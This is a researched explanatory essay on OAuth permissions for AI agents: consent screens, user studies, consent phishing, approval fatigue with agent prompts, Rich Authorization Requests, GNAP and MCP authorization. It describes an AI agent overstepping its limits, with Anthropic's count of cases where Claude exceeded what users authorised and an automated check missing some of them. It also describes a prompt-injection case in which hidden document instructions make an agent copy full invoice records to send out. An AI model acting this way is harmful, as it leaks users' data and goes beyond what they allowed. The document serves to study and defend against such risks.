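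Google expires refresh tokens after six months without use, which removes abandoned grants but not unused scopes on an active token. As long as Alice's agent reads her calendar, it also keeps `gmail.send`, even if it has not sent an email for a year. The limit would also have done little to protect companies that were actively using Drift.

A provider could instead record when a client last used each scope and withdraw the idle ones. This would remove scopes left over from discontinued features, but it could also break a task that runs once a year. Clients would then have to handle losing scopes they were previously granted.

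### Letting people refuse part of a request

Apps face a similar problem when users can refuse individual permissions. Dimova and colleagues found that 5 of the 33 login providers allowed this in 2021. Facebook put the choices behind an extra click and preselected them all, while Google was introducing a screen that listed them with none selected. Many apps could probably tolerate a refusal, since the 65 sites discussed earlier worked normally with minimal scopes. But the researchers suggest that developers might request more through Facebook because they expect users to remove whatever they dislike.

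Cloudflare, which provides security and hosting for websites, had an all-or-nothing consent screen until 2026. It first let users choose which of their accounts an app could reach, a change described in *Improved OAuth experience for consent and management* (2026). Later that year, it introduced optional scopes. Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez give MCP servers as a motivating example in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*. A server might request every permission an agent could conceivably use, but most users would not want an agent to have them all.

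The developer marks each scope as required or optional. In Cloudflare's example, an app requests four scopes. Reading the user's details and changing their programs are required, while changing stored data and reading information about their domains are optional. A user can untick either optional scope and still connect the app. If the app later requests only some of its scopes, the consent screen shows only those.

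This differs from Google's approach, where the user chooses which permissions to grant and the app finds out afterwards. Cloudflare's version prevents users from accidentally refusing a permission the app needs to work. But it also lets the developer, who has an incentive to ask for too much, decide which permissions users may refuse. If the developer marks none as optional, users must accept all of them or none, as before.

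Apps have to do more work in return. As with Google's partial consent, they must check which scopes they received and switch off any feature whose scope is missing. InfoQ says they should also tell the user why, because an unexplained error looks like a broken product. For agents, it recommends requiring read access, making write access optional, and having the agent stop instead of improvising when it lacks a permission.

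When a user refuses a permission, stopping may be harder for an agent than for an ordinary app. For example, if Alice refuses `gmail.send` but lets her agent edit her calendar, the agent can still reach event guests through Google's event notifications.

Cloudflare also selects all the requested scopes by default, which Vargas and colleagues say avoids turning the consent screen into a long checklist. Users therefore get a narrower grant only if they notice a permission the agent doesn't need and understand it well enough to untick it.

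## Do people understand the permissions they approve?

Research on consent screens suggests that few people will notice and untick an unnecessary permission. A person may not read the screen, or may read it and misunderstand the words. They may understand it but have no acceptable way to refuse, or they may approve it and later forget that they did. Clearer wording mainly helps with misunderstanding, so it matters which of these problems is most common.

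### Not reading

Much of the early evidence comes from phones. Android used to list an app's permissions on the last page before installation, where the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported two studies of whether people read this list. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

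People often overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 25 people use their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. They asked each person to install an app for finding coupons and then describe the page they had just gone through. Of the 24 people whose results counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the page listed them, and ten did not know the page listed permissions.

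Three of the ten people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning at the time, so users could learn little from seeing one about whether an app was risky.

*My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!*, Egelman's laboratory experiment on Facebook login, varied how trustworthy the websites looked, how much data they requested, and how the consent screen was laid out. None of these differences had an observable effect, probably because participants didn't read the screens. Yet 88% broadly understood what data the websites would collect, perhaps because they already knew how Facebook login worked. Such general knowledge doesn't help people notice when a particular request is unusually broad.

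### Misunderstanding the words

Felt and colleagues also tested comprehension. They showed 302 of their survey respondents three permissions each and asked what each one allowed an app to do. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. By that standard, only eight people answered all three questions correctly and 21% of all answers were correct, though 53% included at least one correct option.

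Some mistakes probably came from the screen. Android displayed the permission "Directly call phone numbers" under a larger heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly chose "Place phone calls", but 27 thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card. The researchers also discovered after writing the quiz that any Android app could view and edit the user's photos without asking for permission, which is access that a list of permissions does not show.

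Facebook tried to make its permissions easier to understand by combining them. It had eight permissions for posting to a user's profile, such as uploading photos or updating their status. If a website requested any one of these, Facebook granted all eight and told the user that the site would like to "post to Facebook for you". Robinson and Bonneau reported this as a possible security bug, and Facebook replied that the broader set was easier for users to understand (*Cognitive Disconnect*, 2014).

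Robinson and Bonneau tested that explanation on 600 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Nearly all had seen a Facebook login before. Half saw a screen requesting permission to read particular kinds of data, and the other half saw the combined request to post. They then chose from a list what the requesting website would be able to do. On average, people recognised the individual read permissions about 80% of the time, but those who saw the posting request generally did not understand how many kinds of posting it allowed.

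In another of their surveys, people were more likely to realise that a website could upload photos if it was a photo-sharing site. Facebook let every site with posting access upload photos, so people were guessing from the site's purpose.

These results suggest that fewer, broader permissions are not necessarily easier to understand. They do not prove that splitting a permission makes it clearer, because reading data and posting it differ in other ways too. The survey also asked people to study the screen, which many would not have done otherwise.

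*OAuthHub* (2026) describes a more recent online survey, in which participants did much better on an easier question. The survey covered requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. Between 91% and 97% of participants understood that the ordinary OAuth request would give the app full access to the personal data concerned. People can evidently recognise a broad scope when a researcher directs their attention to it, but that is easier than knowing, for example, that permission to edit calendar events also allows an agent to invite strangers.

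### Understanding without a real choice

The OAuthHub survey also asked people how likely they were to grant access. More than 40% were more likely to deny the ordinary requests, and participants accepted narrower versions more readily. But people connecting one of these apps in real life usually see only the request its developer wrote, and if they dislike it, they have to give up the feature.

The most detailed study of Google users suggests that many accept permissions they consider unnecessary. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 people and invited them to a second survey, which 214 completed. For the second survey, participants installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps connected to their account, so the researchers could ask about apps each person had approved.

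Of the 143 participants with at least one such app, 61% had granted a permission they now rated as not necessary, and 46% were concerned or very concerned about at least one permission. Some may have changed their minds since approving it. But Google's consent screens for many popular apps were still all-or-nothing in September 2021, even though it had announced finer control in 2018. Partial consent, which Google and Cloudflare now offer, addresses this problem more directly than better wording would.

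People also make different choices when they can compare alternatives. In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023) showed 200 people the login page of one of four websites, such as Airbnb or the New York Times. Participants could log in with Google, Facebook, Apple or an email address, and they mostly gave convenience and habit as reasons for their choice. When the researchers then showed them what personal data the website would get through each option, many switched to a more private one.

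The participants were choosing from screenshots, and the information about data had just made them think about privacy. Switching was also easy because every option led to the same website. Comparing agents takes more work. In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions that Claude's did not, but a user would normally have had to start connecting both to see the difference.

### Forgetting

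Balash and colleagues showed 143 participants up to three of the apps connected to their Google accounts: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. A third could not remember authorizing at least one of them, and almost half had not known that at least one could access their account data.

Asking people about their connected apps would have missed many of these grants. In the first survey, 203 people said they had never given a third-party app access to their Google account or were unsure whether they had. Of the 95 who returned for the second survey, 52 had given an app access.

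The apps had held their access for 285 days on average. Several participants had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised to find it still connected. Deleting an app doesn't revoke its access, which the user has to do separately in their Google account settings. About four in five participants said they rarely or never checked the list of connected apps there.

After seeing their own lists, 95% said they would like a reminder to review them at least once a year. People may say this to please a researcher and then ignore the reminder. The researchers also suggested that Google could automatically revoke access for unused apps, which doesn't depend on the user remembering.

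Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most commercial agents allowed this, although the research on Google accounts suggests that few people will use such a setting unless prompted.

### When the screen is genuine but the app is not

In consent phishing, an attacker tricks someone into approving a malicious app. Unlike ordinary phishing, it doesn't need a fake login page. As Tuxxin's *OAuth Consent Phishing* explains, the attacker registers a real app with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, requests broad permissions and sends the victim a link. The victim signs in on the provider's real website and sees a real consent screen. If they approve, the provider gives the attacker's app an access token.

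The best-known case began on 3 May 2017. Gmail users received an email, often from someone they knew, inviting them to open a shared document. The link led to Google's real sign-in system, where an app called "Google Docs" requested permission to manage their email and contacts. Someone unconnected to Google had chosen that name when registering the app. Once a user approved, the app sent the same invitation to their contacts, so it spread from account to account as a worm. Google said it stopped the campaign within about an hour and that fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users were affected.

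The usual advice to check the web address and security certificate would not have helped, because both were correct. Someone who read the permissions might have wondered why Google Docs, a Google product, needed permission to manage their email. But the name, which was the only part of the screen the attacker controlled, provided a reassuring explanation.

Some users also trust an app because Google displays the request. Balash and colleagues found this in a small number of written answers. One participant reasoned that an app must be safe "since it partnered with Google", although any developer can register an app.

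After the worm, Google tightened its checks on app names and, in July 2017, introduced a warning screen for apps it had not verified. By 2023, according to Morkonda and colleagues, Google checked the name and web address that an app displayed on the consent screen and required a security assessment for apps that requested access to Gmail. Microsoft began verifying publishers' identities, and in 2020 it stopped users from approving many new apps from unverified publishers.

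These checks make it harder to impersonate a known company, but consent phishing continues. Abnormal AI's *The App You Approved in Ten Seconds* (2026) warns that changing the password does not cancel the attacker's token, although Google does cancel refresh tokens with Gmail scopes. Otherwise, the victim has to find the app in their account settings and remove it, which is difficult if they do not remember approving it or if it has a familiar name.

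Agents may make a malicious request harder to recognise. A request to read email looks suspicious from a torch app, but a request for access to email, files and contacts looks normal from an assistant.

### Agents that ask again and again

An OAuth consent screen usually appears once, when a person connects an app. Many agents also show prompts while they work, asking permission to run a command, change a file or send a message. These prompts come from the agent's own software and do not change the OAuth grant. They can show the exact operation, which a consent screen cannot. But they appear much more often, and people get used to approving them.

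The largest figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026 according to its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently paying attention, though they may have been objecting to the programming approach rather than a security risk.

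To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

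The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where approving a bad command couldn't damage their own work, so they might be more careful on a real project. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. But the decline over a session matches other researchers' findings on repeated warnings, and it is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

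Developers' own accounts are more favourable, though many admit to skimming. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

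About three-quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more comfortable granting read-only access. But 58.9% said they would never let an agent access their email or other personal information, so many would reject even read-only access to a mailbox. Most OAuth scopes distinguish reading from writing, which covers only part of what these people care about.

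Many users eventually turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of them had a rule so broad that it allowed practically any command. These users give up limits to avoid interruptions, much as developers request broad OAuth scopes to avoid a second consent screen.

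Prompts can also be too technical to help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

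### Do better prompts help?

Experiments show that people make fewer mistakes when a prompt explains what an action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that an ordinary prompt would miss. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

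The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
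| The same facts, plus a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The biggest improvement came from adding information. The last two versions contained the same facts, and there is only weak evidence that organising them better reduced mistakes. After adjustment, the better-organised version had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

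It also took twice as long as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, so the experiment could not show whether they would keep reading after 50. Half of the requests were also unsafe, which gave the volunteers more reason to look closely than a user would have in normal work.

Slowing people down can help them understand, but it does not necessarily change what they approve. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports an experiment in which 293 parents read the privacy policy of a children's learning app and took a quiz. Some versions highlighted important terms, explained them in plain language or made parents read more slowly, and the results suggested that these measures could help parents understand the policy. Three versions required parents who scored below 80% to review the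 policy and retake the quiz. In the others, 97.3% of the parents who scored below 80% still consented.

A quiz might be reasonable before a person gives an agent permanent access to their mailbox, though it would be unbearable before every operation. The provider would have to accept that some people would give up, and developers who connect to its service would probably object.

People could also decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant.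 The third group first wrote rules for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

These categories are much closer to ordinary language than most OAuth scopes, yet the group with rules had the weakest protection. It blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The group that approved every action blocked 60%, and the group with the model blocked 54%. (The difference from the second of these was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.)

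The rules mostly failed because participants used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then often said yes when the assistant asked. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went through despite being beyond the task. All three groups reported a similar sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how much participants blocked.

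Some of these approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it, as did most people in the other groups. The call was outside the task, but a traveller might welcome it. About half of those asked in the rules group also approved a public post about the user's travels, which is harder to defend. No real money or privacy was at stake, so participants might have been stricter with their own accounts.

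Software could also learn a person's preferences and answer some prompts for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant should be able to share in various situations. A model trained on such answers predicted people's choices correctly 85.1% of the time. This would reduce interruptions, but participants in the study often granted too much or too little access, and a model that predicts their choices accurately will repeat those mistakes.

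Anthropic has gone further and changed the default to auto mode, in which a separate model checks Claude Code's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous or outside what the user requested. The model blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment with paid testers, who blocked 13.6%. This is strong evidence that an automated check can catch obvious dangers better than a tired person.

The evidence is weaker for actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes may not mean to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check should not replace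 careful human review of high-stakes systems. The check also does not narrow the OAuth grant.

### When an administrator decides

At work, an administrator can approve or refuse apps for everyone. This spares employees a decision that many would make badly. It also blocks consent phishing, because even if an employee clicks "Accept", the app cannot get access without the administrator's approval.

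Without such a rule, one person's choice can expose company data. Hackread's *Entra ID OAuth Consent Can Grant ChatGPT Access to Emails* describes an employee who connected ChatGPT to a work account and granted it permission to read email. The app was genuine, and the employee may have fully understood the request. But the emails also contained information about colleagues and customers, who had no say in the decision.

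How much access an approval gives an app depends on the type of permission. Longo and colleagues describe three types in Microsoft 365. With a delegated permission, an app acts for a signed-in user and can reach only what that user can. An application permission works without a signed-in user and may cover the whole organisation's mailboxes or files. The third type, in Microsoft Teams, covers a single team or chat, so a person who owns two teams can give an app access to only one of them. This leaves the decision to someone who knows what the team's data contains and limits the effect of a mistake.

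When an administrator approves permissions for a whole company, mistakes can do more harm, because one wrongly approved application permission may expose everybody's data. The administrator also usually doesn't know the task. They can decide whether a calendar agent is trustworthy enough for the company, but not whether it should move a particular meeting. If they approve broad access so that the agent can handle any request, the employee's only protection is the agent's own prompts. If they refuse, some employees may copy the data into a personal account, where the company has even less control.

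MCP has an extension for this kind of central approval in companies. A personal account like Alice's has no administrator. Google can check the app's identity and review its use of sensitive scopes, but Alice still has to decide whether to grant them.

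## What happened when OAuth was made more expressive?

Alice can only judge the request on her screen, and an ordinary scope cannot specify her meeting. In May 2023 the IETF published an OAuth extension, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), as RFC 9396. The extension, usually shortened to RAR, adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, in which a client describes the access it wants in typed data fields. For example, a client can request permission to transfer €45 to a named merchant instead of permission to make transfers in general.

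Some banking systems now require RAR, but few other services appear to use it. Google and Microsoft have made some of their permissions more precise in a simpler way. The person picks a file or a team, and the client gets access only to that file or team.

### From a label to a set of fields

Suppose a user wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. With ordinary scopes, the agent might request this:

```
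scope=payments
```

With RAR it could send the following instead, adapted from an example by Lodderstedt and colleagues:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00" },
    "creditorName": "Bob",
    "creditorAccount": { "number": "12345678" }
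  }
]
```

The parameter holds a list of objects, each describing one piece of access. Every object must have a `type`, which determines what other fields it can contain. Here, `instructedAmount` and the two `creditor` fields exist only because the bank included them when it defined `payment_initiation`.

The standard also provides five optional fields that any type can use:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
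|---|---|---|
| `locations` | The servers where the client will use the access | A bank's payments address |
| `actions` | What the client may do | `read`, `cancel` |
| `datatypes` | The kinds of data it may reach | `contacts`, `photos` |
| `identifier` | One specific object | An account number |
| `privileges` | A level of access | `admin` |

Only the field names are standard. Each API defines which values it accepts and what they mean, so `read` can cover different things at different services.

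A client that lists several values in one object is requesting every combination of them. If it lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos`, it is requesting all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to send two separate objects. A developer who combines them to save space will request more access than the client needs.

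Structured requests can address all four kinds of coarseness, including duration. In one of the standard's examples, a lender requests 30 days of access to a person's tax declaration for a single year. In another, a client requests permission to sign two documents and includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each. The resulting token cannot be used to sign a document with different contents.

### How the request becomes a grant

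The authorization server first checks each object against the definition of its type. It must reject the request if it finds an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. A server may ignore scopes it does not recognise, but if it ignored an unfamiliar spending limit, it might approve payments of any size.

The server then shows the user everything the client has requested, including any ordinary scopes in the same request. Moore (2026), in *RFC 9396*, explains that the screen can show the user the amount and the merchant instead of just that an app wants access to payments. The standard does not specify the wording or layout, however, so each provider has to design a way to display each type.

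An example in *Rich Authorization Requests*, from the documentation for the open-source authorization server Jans, adds a field that describes the request in plain English. If the client writes this description, the server has to check that the description matches the other fields. Otherwise, a malicious client could describe a large payment as a small one.

The user can approve less than the client requested, and can also fill in details the client left blank. For example, a budgeting app might request access to account information without naming an account. The user picks one on the bank's page, and the bank adds that account to the grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues give a similar example in which the user selects a medical record whose number the client does not know.

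When the server issues an access token, it must tell the client what the user granted, although it may leave out some values. The client can later request a token with less access than the full grant, such as one that can list accounts but not make payments.

The resource server also needs the approved details, which it can read from the token or get from the authorization server. It must then check every call against them. If the bank shows "$100 to Bob" on the consent screen but checks only that the token permits payments, the agent can still send any amount to anyone. The bank's definition of the type must also specify whether the agent may pay Bob once or every day.

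More detailed requests can expose more private information. A request normally passes through the user's browser as part of a web address, which can leak to other sites. A request for `payments` reveals little, but a structured one may include a payee's name and account number. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest that clients first send the details directly to the authorization server, then pass only a short reference through the browser.

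### Alice's request in fields

Google would have to define suitable types before Alice's agent could use RAR for her meeting. With invented types, the request might look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "calendar_event",
    "actions": ["reschedule"],
    "identifier": "event-4821",
    "newDate": "2026-12-11"
  },
  {
    "type": "email",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipients": ["bob@example.com", "mei@example.com"],
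    "maxMessages": 1
  }
]
```

This request is much narrower than `calendar.events.owned` and `gmail.send`. The agent could not delete the meeting, change any other event or email Alice's appointments to a stranger. It could still write something inappropriate to Bob and Mei, because the request does not limit the message's content.

But the agent cannot write this request until it has found the meeting and its attendees. It would first need permission to read the calendar, perhaps only the events for one week, so Alice would see one consent screen before the search and another before the change. Sharma and colleagues object more broadly that if each request contains the exact values for one call, the user is back to approving every step. RAR also doesn't help with values that do not exist yet when the user gives permission.

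A type could avoid some of these interruptions by describing a wider set of operations. For example, it might let the agent reschedule any of Alice's events that week or email anyone already invited to them. Alice would see fewer requests, but approving each one would permit more than she asked for.

### What the standard leaves open

RAR standardizes the structure of a request but does not define types for common tasks. Each authorization server decides which types it supports, just as it does with scopes. One calendar service could offer a `reschedule` action while another offers `update`, which also allows changes to the guest list. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that groups of services sharing a type name it with a web address they control. This prevents two groups from accidentally using the same name for different things, but the services in each group still have to agree on what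 their type means.

A server also has no general way to tell whether one request asks for more access than another, which it needs to know when it decides whether an earlier approval covers a new request. Permission to write might include permission to read at one service but not at another. Comparing the text of the requests does not help much, because removing the `creditorName` field makes a request shorter but might allow payments to anyone. The server therefore needs separate comparison rules for each type.

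Finally, clients have no standard way to learn how to write a valid request. A server can publish the names of its types, but a name such as `payment_initiation` does not show which fields the type requires, so developers have to look them up in the documentation.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft for the IETF's OAuth working group, proposes two solutions. First, a server could publish a machine-readable description of each type, with its fields and some examples. Second, when a client tries an action without permission, the resource server could send back the exact authorization details the client needs. For example, if an agent tried to pay €100 without permission, the bank would refuse and return an object containing the amount and the payee's account. The agent could send that object to the authorization server, ask the user to approve it and then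 try again.

The refusal can also include a reference code, which lets the client check, without understanding the details, whether it already has a suitable token. Zehavi recommends that a client try once with a stored token and once with a new one, then stop, so that it doesn't keep asking the user for the same approval.

These changes would make it easier for an agent to use an unfamiliar service, but they would not make the service's terms easier for the user to understand or stop two services from describing the same action differently. Several proposals for agent permissions build on RAR and have the same problems.

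### Starting again with GNAP

Some of the people involved in OAuth also tried a new design. *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP)* (Richer and Imbault, 2024), published as RFC 9635, defines a separate way for software to request and receive access. It grew out of an earlier proposal called transactional authorization.

In OAuth, a client chooses its scopes and the type of approval process at the start. IDPro's *Moving Beyond OAuth 2 With Transactional Authorization* describes an alternative in which the client contacts the authorization server directly and opens a transaction that both can modify as they learn more. The server might issue a token immediately, or it might decide the user needs to approve something first and work out with the client how to ask.

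This suits an agent whose needs change during a task better than a single fixed request. But the client and server still need a common vocabulary for what the client wants to do with a calendar or email, and a new negotiation protocol does not supply one. Providers would also have to support the protocol alongside or in place of their existing OAuth systems, whereas they can add RAR to those systems.

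### Who uses structured requests?

RAR came largely from open banking, in which banks let customers share account data with other companies or make payments through them. Lodderstedt said the group had analyzed open-banking systems and found that all of them needed to extend OAuth because scopes could not carry enough information. In the UK, for example, a client first registers the details of its request with the bank and gets a consent ID, which it then uses in the OAuth request. This works, but clients have to support a method specific to one system.

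Lodderstedt made this argument in Heenan's *RAR requirement may be unnecessary?*, a discussion about FAPI 2.0. FAPI is a set of stricter OAuth rules for services such as banking, written by a working group at the OpenID Foundation, a standards organisation. The draft required every authorization server to support RAR, and Heenan questioned whether services with simple needs should have to.

Other participants gave reasons for leaving it out. One pointed out that RAR would not in itself make a service more secure, so a company that wanted FAPI's security improvements should not have to redesign its requests. Brian Campbell, one of RAR's authors, thought scopes were insufficient in far fewer than half of cases. Heenan added that RAR alone could not replace the UK's method, which also let clients check the status of a consent and renew it after 90 days. UK banks might have had to maintain both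 systems for a while.

The main argument for the requirement was about software vendors. Lodderstedt suspected that many would not support RAR if it was optional, and their customers would then have to invent their own methods. Another participant worried that banks would choose features based on what their vendors offered.

The group eventually agreed to require servers to support RAR only when scopes were not expressive enough. A draft of the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* recommends this support but does not require it. In *Standardized and Fine-Grained Authorization with OAuth 2 Grant Management*, the Foundation was still looking for early adopters and explained that many existing banking systems had launched before a standard was available.

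The United Arab Emirates made the opposite choice. FAPI 2.0 only suggests RAR, but Open Finance UAE's *Security Profile* makes it compulsory for the country's open-finance system. The profile's general reasoning is that every optional feature creates work for the companies that connect to banks. In Brazil, banks could originally choose between two sign-in methods for clients and decide whether to accept requests sent in advance, so clients had to support four combinations until the rules removed the choice.

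A newer version of the UAE's rules, UAE Open Finance's *Consent Requirements*, also addresses scope creep by forbidding companies from requesting permissions for features they might add later. A service that needs only account balances must not request transaction history. Banks can reject a request based on its authorization details before the customer sees it. The rule is easier to enforce than a general instruction to request the minimum, because the system covers a limited set of financial services. It would be much harder to judge what a general-purpose agent needs.

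Even in this system, a precise request can create a permanent grant if nobody sets an expiry date. The older security profile, which the UAE has since replaced, required banks to issue refresh tokens that never expired when a consent had no end date. If a bank's software could not do that, the tokens had to last more than 100 years.

Moore found that RAR is also used outside banking, by digital identity wallets that request particular credentials. Auth0 and other large login providers have added support for it. A telecoms project considered using RAR to link permissions to the legal purpose for collecting data, but this was still a proposal in early 2026. Moore concluded that broader use by APIs was just beginning.

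API Evangelist's *Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)* describes RAR as effectively absent from published API contracts, the machine-readable files in which companies describe their APIs. The finding comes from a study of 14,195 such files, reported in API Evangelist's *The OAuth 2.0 Standard* (2026). The study probably understates real use because OpenAPI, the main format for these files, has a standard place to list scopes but none for authorization details. Even scopes appeared in only 15.3% of the files, though many of the other APIs may not use OAuth. The result is still consistent with Moore's assessment.

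The work involved probably explains much of the slow uptake. To add a RAR type, a provider has to do everything a new scope requires, and also define the fields, design a screen for their values, write rules for comparing requests, and check those values whenever the client makes a call. Most providers already have scopes that work well enough for their existing apps. A bank has a stronger reason to do the extra work, since a mistake about an amount or payee can cost a customer money immediately.

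### Letting the person choose the object

Google Drive offers a simpler way to limit access. An app with the `drive.file` scope can open Google's file picker, a window that shows the user's files. When the user selects one, the app gets access to that file but not to the rest of the Drive.

The picker resembles user-driven access control, an older research idea in which an ordinary action also serves as permission. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, when someone drags a file into an upload box, the system treats this as permission to upload only that file, without a separate prompt about access.

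Google's picker is less precise than that, because `drive.file` lets an app see, edit and delete the files the user selects. Someone who selects a contract to get a summary also lets the app change it, and this access can continue after the summary is finished.

Microsoft Teams has a similar kind of permission, called resource-specific consent, that covers a single team or chat. The permission's name identifies the type of object, as in `MeetingStage.Write.Chat`, and the app can reach the team or chat where the owner installs it. Unlike `drive.file`, these permissions can also allow some actions without allowing others.

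Some permissions are very narrow. Longo and colleagues found that almost 40% of the 19 AI translation apps they studied requested only one permission, usually the one for switching a meeting participant's incoming audio on or off. Other apps with similar functions requested between 10 and 20. The narrow permission was evidently enough for some products, but other developers still asked for more.

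Resource-specific consent also seems uncommon. Of roughly 2,800 apps in the Teams store in September 2025, only 347 listed any such permissions. Some of the others may not have needed access to a team's data, and store listings are often incomplete, so the count does not show how many apps could have used these permissions.

### Reading a request or making a choice

The two approaches ask different things of the user and can express different limits:

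| | Structured request | Choosing the object |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Any that the provider defines | Usually set by a general label |
| Objects | Named individually or described by a condition | Those the person can find and select |
| Amounts, recipients and dates | Can be included | Usually cannot |
| Duration | Can be included | Often lasts until someone removes the access |
| What the person does | Reads and checks the details | Finds and selects the object |

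A structured request can cover objects that a user cannot select in a picker. One example by Lodderstedt and colleagues covers photos taken at particular locations, which could include photos that do not exist yet. An agent that works overnight might need this kind of condition, because nobody will be available to choose each new object.

However, a more detailed request protects people only if they read it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing the exact details of an action helped, but people still approved many unsafe requests. A structured consent screen might have similar results, although the experiment did not test RAR.

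A picker depends less on careful reading because users have to select a file before the app can open it, and they usually know which one they want. They can still choose the wrong item, or select everything if the picker allows it. But they are much less likely to share a whole mailbox by accident if nothing is selected at first and they have to choose which message the agent may read.

RAR can also combine the two approaches, as it does when a bank customer fills in the missing account. Alice's agent could request permission to reschedule one event without saying which. Google would show her calendar, she would select the meeting, and Google would add its identifier to the grant. The agent could then move that meeting but not read or change anything else. Alice would have to find the meeting herself, which is part of what she asked the agent to do. That might take a few seconds for one meeting,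 but would be tedious if she wanted the agent to reorganise her whole month.

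## How do today's agent protocols decide what an agent may do?

Most agents still request access with ordinary scopes. The OAuth standards that MCP's authorization rules build on do not include RAR, so an agent that connects to an MCP server requests the same kind of short labels as any other client. MCP adds a way for the agent to find out which labels to request, even at a server its developer has never seen.

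A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server offers an agent tools, such as one that finds events and one that moves them. In OAuth's terms, the server is the resource server and the agent is the client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out the current authorization procedure, as revised on 28 July 2026. That revision made six changes, and Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that all of them clarify established OAuth practice.

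The procedure does not cover every server. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can accept requests from anyone. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client, a method called STDIO, should not follow the procedure. They take their credentials from the computer's settings, where the user might have stored a GitHub token. If it is a classic token, the agent can do everything the token's broad scopes allow, and no consent screen appears when it connects.

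### Connecting to a new server

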